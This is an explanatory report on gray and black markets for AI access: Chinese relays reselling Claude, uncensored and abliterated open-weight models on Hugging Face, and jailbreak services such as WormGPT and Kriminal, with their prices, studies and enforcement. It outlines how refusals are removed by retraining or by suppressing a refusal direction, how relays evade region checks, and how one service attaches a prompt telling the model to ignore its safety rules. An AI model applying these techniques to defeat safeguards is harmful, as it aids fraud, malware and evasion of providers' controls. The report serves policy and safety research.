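# Gray markets for modified and jailbroken AI models, and how well enforcement works against them

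## What is sold, who buys it and when the market is gray

In gray markets for AI, sellers offer models or access to them through channels that the models' makers forbid or never approved. These markets exist because the makers of leading models refuse some requests and some customers, and many people will pay to get around these limits.

In an ordinary purchase, a programmer in China buys access to Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, to write code. Anthropic does not serve China, so she uses a relay, a middleman server abroad that forwards her requests to Claude through accounts its operator controls and returns the answers. She pays in yuan by WeChat or Alipay and points her software at the relay's address instead of Anthropic's. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a trade that operates in public, with professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists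 among the customers and prices as low as a tenth of the official ones. An occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building, cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, said that six of its roughly 30 tenants are in this business.

### What a provider can see

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. To produce a reply, a computer combines the weights with the user's text and generates one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies bill by the token. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that reputable relays charged $7.50 per million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.8, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $4.20.

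Programmers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Keys are worth stealing because anyone who has one can use the model at the owner's expense.

After its first training, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a nerve agent. Developers therefore train it further on requests it should refuse, rewarding refusals until it also refuses requests that were not among the examples. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, along with everything else it has learned. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, without changing the weights. Someone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. The result is an uncensored model, which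 seldom refuses anything. A few developers train models that way from the start.

Whether outsiders can get the weights depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model runs only on the servers of its provider or a licensed host, so every request passes through a company that can log it, scan it and cut off the account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Once they are on a private machine, the developer cannot tell whether the model is running or what it is used for, and cannot recall the copy.

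Closed models can be shut off after release. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to close its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to all foreign nationals. A jailbreak had prompted the order, according to Masnick (2026) in Techdirt's *export controls* posts. Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody, and the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). No government could have shut off a model already copied onto thousands of hard drives. But even with a closed model, it is hard to block only certain people, and relays exploit this. A provider sees the relay's address and account but not the person behind them (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*).

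### Three goods

Most uncensored models are free. Hobbyists alter an open-weight model and post the result on the same public sites that host the original. A seller who charges for one is charging for the convenience of a working chat window and a computer powerful enough to run the model, which the buyer could download for free.

A jailbreak service is a paid chatbot advertised as free of restrictions. The customer cannot see what the service runs on. It may be an uncensored model that anybody can download, or a closed model with a jailbreak added before each question. The seller may also take the payment and deliver nothing. Here too, a patient buyer could often build the same thing for free, so much of what the seller supplies is packaging and the promise of an unrestricted chatbot.

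Resold or stolen access is a different kind of good, because the seller supplies computing time on someone else's closed model, which buyers can't get free beyond trial allowances. Each answer costs the provider money, and providers keep closing accounts, so the seller needs a steady supply of new ones. This matters for enforcement because a relay that runs out of accounts has nothing left to sell, while a published model needs no upkeep and stays available after its publisher is arrested.

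### The buyers

The programmer in the opening example is one of the buyers whom the makers exclude because of their location. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks, including Chinese laws that can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also extended the ban to any firm more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the firm operates. The restrictions affect academics too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 such services, which it calls shadow APIs, through the code behind 187 research papers. Most of those papers' authors worked in places like China where access is restricted, and the study does not treat using these services as misconduct in itself.

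Other people want a discount. In June 2026, China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, published *AI Transfer Stations*, a public warning about relays that lists four attractions: a single entry point to many models, low prices, familiar payment methods and a way around restrictions. Only the last depends on a ban, so opening Claude to China would remove some of the demand, but people looking for a discount would still use relays. The discounts can be extreme. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found a package offering $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, less than two US cents on the dollar.

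Writers and researchers who dislike refusals want an uncensored model. A novelist writing a brutal scene, or a security researcher studying malware, may live in a country with full access and be happy to pay the list price. A cheap Claude account doesn't help them, because Claude would still refuse the same requests.

Criminals also buy access. *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* (龙, 2026) relays an interview in which Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, described a growing underground economy where AI accounts sell at up to 97% off and hackers use the models for extortion and espionage. Some AI companies also buy access for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that developers often do this legitimately with their own models or with permission. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on its outputs, and US agencies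 warned in September 2026 that Chinese firms were doing it on a large scale.

### Gray, legal and black

Traders have long used "gray market" for genuine goods that reach buyers outside the maker's chosen channels, such as a camera bought cheaply in one country and resold in another. Adapted to AI, the term covers sales where the good is lawful to use but somebody breaks a contract or an administrative rule to sell or obtain it, and nobody needs to commit a crime. A sale is black when the supply depends on a crime such as theft, fraud or hacking. If everyone keeps to the contracts and the rules, it is an ordinary legal sale.

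Who can act depends on the type of breach. A company can close an account or sue over a broken contract. A regulator can fine or shut down an unlicensed business, and the police can arrest a thief.

Reselling access to AI models can be legitimate. OpenRouter, an American company, also offers hundreds of models through one API and takes a cut, but it has agreements with the makers. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such businesses from shadow APIs by whether the seller documents how it gets access to the model, whose credentials it uses, and whether a verifiable company runs the service. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs in the study.

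Four cases put the definition under some strain.

*A hobbyist publishes an uncensored model.* Many open-weight models carry licenses, such as Apache 2.0, that let anyone alter and republish them. A hobbyist who does so for free has broken no contract and, in most places, no law. By the definition this is legal, and it is hardly a market because nothing is sold. It becomes gray if the license restricts use, as Meta's does for its Llama models, and the altered version breaks those restrictions. The term "gray" therefore fits modified models poorly, even though they may worry safety researchers more than discounted subscriptions do.

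*A user pays full price through a VPN*, a service that makes an internet connection appear to come from another country. Qian, for example, thanks her VPN for letting her use Claude from mainland China through Singapore. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow use only in line with its policy on supported regions, so the user is in breach of contract and the purchase is gray even though no reseller is involved. The legal status of such access can also change suddenly. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality in June 2026, a foreigner who got past the check would have been evading a US export control as well as breaching the company's terms.

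Splitting one subscription among ten people is a clear example of gray-market resale, because the terms forbid both sharing an account and reselling the service. Chinese regulation may also apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* describes a filing duty for generative AI services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people, and 796 services had filed by the end of February 2026. A login shared by ten people probably doesn't fit that description, but a public relay might. Qian writes that most relays skip the filing and go unpunished, though the risk rises as the business grows.

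It is less clear whether splitting accounts is also a crime. One relay operator, Mo Li (a pseudonym), told the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), that he had served dozens of people from a single account in one day and believed this was lawful. He thinks the criminals are operators who disguise their requests, register accounts in bulk or use stolen cards. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer, says in the same article that reverse engineering a foreign provider's access checks could count under Chinese law as intruding into a computer system, and that an operator with 500,000 yuan in monthly turnover and more than 10,000 users would face three to seven years in prison. She adds that there is no fully compliant way to resell Claude or GPT in mainland China. Mo Li's business is probably still gray, but only as long as his software does nothing to bypass those checks.

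Selling stolen keys is black-market trade, not gray. In August 2026, thieves used password-stealing malware to take over Claude accounts, and Anthropic responded by logging users out and deleting their saved cards, according to 东方财富网's *不偷钱偷算力？* (2026). A seller can also be in the black market without robbing individual customers. IT之家's *男子用AI破解AI平台接口* (2026) reports that a man in Shanghai used more than 4 million accounts to harvest credits from an AI platform and sold the computing power. The court gave him a suspended three-year sentence.

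Buyers can't tell these last two cases apart. Qian notes that accounts opened with stolen cards can go into the same pool as shared subscriptions, and that their share of the pool is hard to verify. A customer may believe she is only breaking a company's rules when she is using access bought with a stolen card. That may be why observers disagree about what to call the trade. The Information calls it a gray market, while *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026), which begins with what appears to be the same Beijing building, calls the sales illegal.

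### How to tell whether enforcement worked

A raid or a mass ban can produce impressive numbers but change very little, usually because of displacement, in which buyers and sellers move to another venue, seller or product. Qian says suppliers can set up a new relay within hours of a ban, and Hultquist describes sellers who promise free replacements for accounts that providers close.

There is a little evidence that fear of punishment deters relay operators. Shanghai police held one operator for 37 days, and in May 2026 he posted a notice saying that he expected to be convicted. Another operator told 中国新闻周刊 that he then saw a competitor hurriedly close a relay that had been running for months, and that he concluded the old way of doing business was finished. This is one man's account of his own circle, so it can't show how many others carried on.

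A chokepoint is a service that many illicit sellers need and few firms supply. Hosting does not look like one for relays. The security firm Team Cymru, whose work Markovic reports, found relays on 457 networks, with no single host carrying more than about 11% of them. Software also looks like a weak candidate. Nearly all of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs, but the code is public and users have copied the newer program's project more than 8,000 times. Payment is a better candidate because many customers use WeChat or Alipay. So are the wholesalers, some of whom now require a Chinese internet license before they will supply a reseller. Using either chokepoint would require someone with power over these firms to act, and Qian judged in spring 2026 that Beijing had little interest in cutting developers off. The intelligence agency's warning a few weeks later suggests this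 may be changing. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) presents the warning as a sign of wider official scrutiny.

If enforcement works, it should change price, availability, quality or the number of users. Measuring the effect means comparing each of these with what would have happened without enforcement. The best comparison is a similar group of sellers that the authorities left alone. If there is no such group, the next best is the trend before the authorities acted.

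Price is the easiest indicator to observe. Enforcement should raise prices by making supply riskier, but a surge in demand also raises them, so a price rise is weak evidence that enforcement is working unless sales fall at the same time. Cuts in official prices can also draw customers away from relays without any enforcement. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in 2026.

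Changes in the number of available services are easy to misread. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had shut by the time they wrote. They describe the market as highly volatile, so an agency that had announced a crackdown that year could have taken credit for closures that might have happened anyway. Team Cymru's count of relays rose from 10,867 to more than 80,000, which could reflect a growing market, a more thorough search or both.

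Quality matters because a seller under pressure can keep the price the same and switch to a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues found signs of such swaps at some of the services they tested. A regulator would most like to know the number of users, but that is the hardest thing to measure. Providers cannot count the people behind a relay, so the available evidence is indirect. In April 2026 Singapore led the world in Claude use per person, which Qian takes as a sign of customers in China connecting through Singapore. If Anthropic blocked those connections and Singapore's figure fell, a regulator still could not tell whether the users had given up or had come back through another country.

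## Uncensored versions of open-weight models

Most uncensored models are on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. The site publishes each model's name, description and download total, so researchers know far more about the supply of these models than about their use.

### Two ways to remove refusals

One way to remove refusals is to retrain the model. Some hobbyists retrain it on a large set of example conversations after deleting those in which the assistant refuses. Others use examples of harmful answers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced 183 models to filtered conversations and 454 to harmful examples. Retraining takes data, computing time and some skill, but it can be cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200.

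The alternative is to edit the weights directly. A model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers while it processes a request. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models. They found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern, which researchers call a direction, as Young (2026) recounts in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* When the team suppressed this direction, the models stopped refusing and otherwise behaved much as before. Hobbyists call the edit "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

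Abliteration made removing a model's refusals cheap because it needs no retraining and only a single graphics card. Free software has since made most of the skill unnecessary too. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes Heretic, a program that chooses the settings automatically and can finish in a few minutes. In it, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that the job used to require a senior data scientist at a leading lab and can now be done on a $400 laptop.

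Heretic's developer has suggested that newer models resist the original form of the edit. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. Young sent the edited models 972 harmful requests and used an automatic judge to count the refusals. After edits that target the refusal direction, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than its predecessor's. With a more recent method that doesn't look for a direction, the range was from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Some newer models are therefore harder to strip of refusals and others are easier, so results from one pair are a poor guide to another. Young also applied the same limit to the search for each edit, and a longer search might remove refusals that survived here.

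### From hobby project to hosted product

In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford released Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an early example of a model retrained on conversations without refusals. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj found that uploads tended to surge after major open-weight models were released, which suggests that hobbyists have a routine ready for each new one. Hobbyists also switch to the best available originals. The share of uncensored models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterward.

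In the data that Lin and colleagues collected up to July 2025, retrained models outnumbered abliterated ones by about three to one. But by spring 2026, abliterated models outnumbered uncensored models made in other ways, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports.

For most of this time, people who wanted an uncensored model had to run it themselves or use a small chat site. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. On August 31, 2026, the start-up Abliteration released an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese lab Z.ai had published earlier that month. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes the target customers as developers annoyed by the caution of models such as Anthropic's Fable 5. The company still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm.

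The investor and podcaster Ejaaz Amahadeen said the product would create a "gray market" for companies that want jailbroken models. In the usual sense of the term, the sale would be gray-market only if it broke GLM-5.3's license or some other rule. No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, so a company that keeps to the license is probably selling a legal product. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that a US company was selling dangerous capabilities with no oversight. Because the company hosts the model itself, a court or regulator could still order it to stop.

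### What the counts include

Lin and colleagues could not install and test the more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, so they used the models' ancestry to infer which ones were uncensored. They gathered 17,104 models and built a graph linking each one to the models and datasets it was built from. Based on the models' descriptions, they labeled 1,218 as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, and trained an algorithm to extend the labels to the rest. A model with a blank description could still count as uncensored if its parent was uncensored or its training data was harmful. The algorithm flagged 11,598 models as uncensored.

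The 11,598 are 68% of the 17,104 models in the graph, but this percentage can't be applied to Hugging Face as a whole, because more than nine in ten of the 17,104 came from searches for words such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd". About three quarters of the 11,598, or 8,647, are compressed copies rather than separate pieces of work. They store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Retraining produced 1,620, merging with other models 744, and abliteration 548.

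To check the labels, the team ran 84 of the flagged models on 55 harmful prompts and judged all 84 uncensored. The sample combined 12 models for each of four production methods with some of the models they were derived from, so it was not a simple random sample.

The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released in 2023. It is a base model, meaning it has had only its first round of training, so it had no refusals to remove. It qualifies because Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks proper safeguards, whatever the reason. A definition that requires someone to have altered the model, or deliberately trained it to answer everything, would exclude it.

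This makes a large difference to the download figures. The study gives an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are ordinary releases by Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, and they account for about 73 million of those downloads, or two fifths. Many of the people who downloaded them probably wanted a free model to build on and had no interest in refusals. Removing these seven barely changes the number of models, but models built on them may also be wrongly counted as uncensored. One of the paper's examples is a model that the team considers likely to be uncensored partly because Mistral's base model has no moderation.

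Sokhansanj's simpler count covers 8,608 text-generating repositories (a repository is a model's page and files) whose names, tags or descriptions matched a list of keywords in September 2025. The keywords include "roleplay", so the count also includes models for interactive fiction whose makers may never have removed a safeguard. Together these repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million at the time for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

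Five of the 1,303 accounts in the data supplied 60.6% of all downloads, and twenty supplied 85.8%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the "top 5%" of providers, but the figures in the body are for five accounts.) The largest account seems to belong to one person and holds 1,593 repositories. Removing a few accounts would interrupt most of the downloads, but perhaps only briefly. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied were already available on other hosting sites.

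The 2026 counts mostly cover abliterated models. Michigan Public reports over 6,000 on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure for July, based on three tags. A public catalog of abliterated models lists more than twice as many.

| Count | Date | What it includes | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
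| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models an algorithm judged uncensored, including compressed copies and some base models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| Michigan Public | Spring 2026 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |
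| Public catalog of abliterated models | 2026 | Edited and retrained models, repackaged copies and every compressed version | Over 15,000 |

The counts in the table probably differ more because of what each one includes than because the number of uncensored models fell in early 2026 and then more than doubled. A search by tag misses models whose publishers didn't use the tag, while the catalog includes every repackaged version it can find, from more than 3,600 authors. The tenfold rise since 2024 is better evidence of growth because it compares counts made the same way. But hobbyists only began using the word "abliterated" in 2024, so the starting figure was bound to be low, and it leaves out the retrained models that already existed.

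These figures can overstate or understate the number of users. Hugging Face counts a new download each time somebody sets up the same model on a fresh rented machine, so one programmer can account for dozens of downloads. But a single downloaded copy can also power a website with thousands of visitors.

### What people build with them

Lin and colleagues found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored text generation. They identified the models behind 65 of them and confirmed that 52 used at least one uncensored model. Of these 52, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 erotic storytelling, with some sites offering more than one. They also found 229 projects on GitHub, most of which were for private use and had harmless purposes.

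The researchers found 32 listings that involved uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for the paid criminal chatbots. These explanations support the idea that a patient buyer doesn't need to pay, although 32 listings are a small sample for drawing conclusions about the criminal trade.

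The paper reaches its total of 43 websites offering "malicious" services by classing erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, alongside hacking. Most of the 43 did not offer hacking help, and adult fiction is lawful in many countries. The label is sometimes fair, however, because some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse.

One of the sites, Muah.AI, charged for access to free models. It renamed two of them, which hid their origin, and sold memberships for $19.99 to $99.99 a month that also included better models and voice calls. It had over 14,000 active users on the chat platform Discord. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid, and they treat this number as a minimum. The trade is a gray market in the strict sense on 25 of the 52 websites, which made commercial use of uncensored models whose licenses forbid it.

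### How often the models comply

Removing refusals makes models comply with more harmful requests, but estimates of the effect vary. The 84 modified models that Lin and colleagues tested answered 69% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 23% for 22 safety-trained models. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. Counting partial answers, the modified models complied with 80.0% of requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One poorly trained DeepSeek model raised the unmodified average by complying with 39%, while the other four complied with 18% or less.

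Sokhansanj favored large and recent models and took the best candidate from each family, so the 80% does not describe a typical model among the 8,608. "Unsafe" also covers more than violence and crime, because some of the requests tested rules specific to China or the European Union.

Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reports the highest compliance rates. Orr is a co-founder of Alice, which sells AI safety testing and so has an interest in alarming results. The company used Heretic to strip refusals from six models, which then complied with 96 to 100% of 110 dangerous prompts. These rates may be higher than the 69% from Lin and colleagues because Alice tested its own edits, made with a current tool, while Lin and colleagues tested whatever hobbyists had posted over several years. Someone who downloads an uncensored model at random may therefore get one that still refuses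 quite often.

### What the edit costs in ability

Editing a model to remove its refusals causes only small losses on general tests. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports changes of at most one point on three standard benchmarks, but a drop of 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the popular answer is wrong. An abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads shows a similar pattern. It lost 0.7 points on MMLU, a broad exam in subjects from history to medicine, and 6.9 on TruthfulQA. The edit may make a model more inclined to agree with common beliefs, or some TruthfulQA questions may be close to the kind that models refuse, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

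Abliteration also has side effects that ordinary benchmarks miss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with their abliterated versions on 21,600 weekly predictions of whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall. The original models never refused the task, yet the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family and 7.4 in the other. One abliterated version was slightly less confident than its original, and the other was clearly more confident. None of the four models had any skill at picking stocks, so the result concerns their tendencies rather than their accuracy, and it covers only two model pairs. Still, a business that uses an abliterated model for decisions should not assume that only its refusals have changed.

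Fafuła also had to discard the data and start again because one of the abliterated models came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. People who download hobbyists' work take the same risk, and many would never notice such a fault.

A bigger limit on misuse is that abliteration lets a model attempt a task but does not teach it how to do it. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The compliance rates above mostly measure whether a model tried. Lin and colleagues also had two language models grade how harmful the answers were, but an answer that looks dangerous may contain malware that doesn't run.

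This is less reassuring than it was in 2023, because the original models have improved. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. Anthropic competes with the makers of open-weight models, so it is not a neutral judge. But if the 12% is right, an uncensored version that kept most of this ability would be useful to some attackers.

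### Tests of terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorists' use of the internet, tried to measure how useful models' answers would be to an attacker, as well as whether the models would answer. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* announced the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. In the pilot, the organization graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and 4 closed. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up and no jailbreak. The graders judged that around a third of the responses gave an attacker more than an ordinary web search would.

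Two of the 27 models were uncensored versions that other people had made and posted publicly. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. These rates agree with Alice's results, but two models are too few to estimate a general rate.

An attacker who wants text-based help with a plot can often get some from a model that nobody has modified, and an uncensored one adds reliability and privacy. Across the whole pilot, only 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the person claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organization's list, and refusal rates varied widely among them. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those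 about matters such as avoiding detection.

Evidence of misuse is still anecdotal. Michigan Public mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. Neither account shows that the model's help was useful.

### Lawful uses and the case for access

Refusals also hinder legitimate work, such as that of criminal courts. A clerk who asks a model to summarize a rape or murder case needs the details, and a safety-trained model may omit or soften them. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* reports that the unmodified model sanitized 12.3% of its summaries, and that abliteration cut this to 3.7%. Abliteration also stopped the model from refusing harmless requests in a standard test, but it raised compliance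 with harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%. A publicly available abliterated version of the same model reached 82.5%, so a court that makes its own, lighter edit can keep more of the safeguards than one that downloads a hobbyist's version.

Schwartz, whose company warns about these models, says they can help catch criminals and support security research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE adds that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The home page of the start-up Abliteration, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testers, content moderators and defense contractors among its intended customers, but this is advertising and does not show who buys. The descriptions on Hugging Face suggest that the main use is role-play. Among the models that Lin and colleagues flagged, 3,446 were for erotic or dark role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity.

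Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, objects to safety training on political grounds. He calls it "censorship" and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he told Michigan Public, they will stay in power forever. His argument rests on the assumption that ordinary people gain more from access than attackers do, not on how many people use the models well. Nobody has the usage data to check that assumption.

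Weidmann also compares AI to a search engine, a tool that criminals will use along with everyone else. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but he objects to giving finished models to people who would not have gone to the trouble. Each improvement in Heretic weakens that objection a little, because downloading a finished model now often saves only minutes of work. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether Hugging Face should host abliterated models.

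## Jailbreak services and chatbots sold to criminals

Sellers of jailbreak services such as WormGPT and FraudGPT often imply that they have built a special model for crime. When researchers have been able to examine these services, they have mostly found a rented closed model with a jailbreak or an ordinary open-weight model instructed to act unrestricted. In some cases, the researchers paid and received nothing.

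### WormGPT and the services of 2023

WormGPT went on sale in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, for €109 a month. Its seller promised it would produce malicious code, scam websites and phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. Competitors appeared within weeks, and the number of advertisements for such services rose from two to 12 in July and August.

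*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of the trade, found that the commercial market was small in 2023. The team searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 25 advertisements for 14 services, from 11 sellers. The study's total of 212 "malicious services", collected between February and September 2023, is much larger because it includes 198 free chatbots that people had built on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites for making custom chatbots. A free chatbot was counted if a filter flagged its title, description or other visible text as unsafe for work and it gave at least one usable answer in three tries at a harmful request. These criteria are loose, so some of the 198 may have been general jailbreaks and not tools for crime.

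It was also unreliable. The team obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. It also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT in cryptocurrency but never received access. Other customers complained on forums that they too had paid for WormGPT and received nothing. The seller of another service, DarkBERT, became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it worked, and refused to sell.

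WormGPT still made money. *Malla* traced $28,325 in payments to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between July 20 and September 12, 2023. There were only 84 payments, so these addresses probably had dozens of customers. *Malla* reports that the amounts matched WormGPT's prices, but the 57 Ethereum payments averaged $27, far below the monthly fee. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged $992, so a few large purchases may account for most of the income. WormGPT's seller then closed the project and blamed media pressure.

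The team tested the nine services it had by sending each one 31 harmful requests, each request three times. The table shows the seven services whose underlying model the researchers could identify or infer, with the share of each service's answers to coding requests that contained code that would at least compile or parse.

| Service | Price | Model behind it | Answers with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
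| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% |

Price did not predict quality. XXXGPT cost $90 a month, but only 14% of its answers to coding requests contained any code. Three of the services ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, and their results ranged from 5% to 67%, so the difference must come from what the sellers added, such as the jailbreak.

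The researchers asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws in a piece of call-center software and received 50. Of these, 22 compiled but none worked, and more than a third of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. The services did better against practice programs with deliberate weaknesses, where seven attacks succeeded. The services' phishing emails were also poor. In a survey, 83 people recognized 78% of them, compared with 69% of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. However, the participants also flagged more than a third of the genuine emails, and they saw no sender addresses.

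These tests are a poor guide to what a jailbreak service can do today, because the models behind the brands have improved enormously since GPT-3.5. The study's findings about how the businesses depend on their suppliers are less dated. Six of the seven services in the table ran on OpenAI's models. When OpenAI retired its old Davinci models on January 4, 2024, three of the nine services the team had obtained (WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT) stopped working, although the change was routine and not meant to close them. By March 2024 only four of the nine still worked, but 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so counting advertisements would have shown almost no change.

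### New names for rented models

After WormGPT closed, other sellers took over its name. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* describes two versions that the security company Cato Networks tested. One, which a seller advertised in October 2024, ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. The other appeared in February 2025 and ran on xAI's closed model Grok. Customers subscribed to both and used them through Telegram chatbots. According to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, sellers of the newer services typically charged €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and some offered a private installation for €5,000. Cato concluded that the new WormGPTs were adaptations of existing models.

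Kriminal is the best-documented recent example of a rented model. The service has a public website and five price tiers, and it takes cryptocurrency without checking customers' identities. In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown published an analysis of the code behind the site, which showed that Kriminal forwards customers' questions to legitimate AI companies and resells the answers. Its operators claim otherwise on a cybercrime network, where they advertise it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". According to SiliconANGLE, Kriminal attaches the same block of text to every request, telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

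ThreatDown has good evidence that the main model is Grok. The code lists xAI as the provider, and the chatbot said it was Grok 4 when the researchers asked it to drop its persona. The code is the stronger evidence, because an operator can program a chatbot to claim to be any model. The link to Anthropic's Claude is not well supported. The code lists Claude for long documents, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* notes that the code does not show how Kriminal got access, and the chatbot did not confirm the link.

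If Kriminal depends on Grok, xAI could interrupt the service by closing the accounts it uses. The operators would then need new accounts or another model. The site also relies on outside companies for web search, payments and protection against attacks on its servers.

Much less is known about two other services from the same period. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes Luciferus, an "uncensored" service that its sellers advertise underground. Sophos, a security company, argues that the lack of restrictions makes it easier for unskilled people to enter cybercrime. Ticong (2026), in *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, relays a warning from another security company, Trellix, that MessiahGPT's sellers promise criminals ransomware, phishing kits, malware and help with exploiting data breaches. These advertisements don't prove that the services work, and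 WormGPT's customers found that a product can fall short of its advertising.

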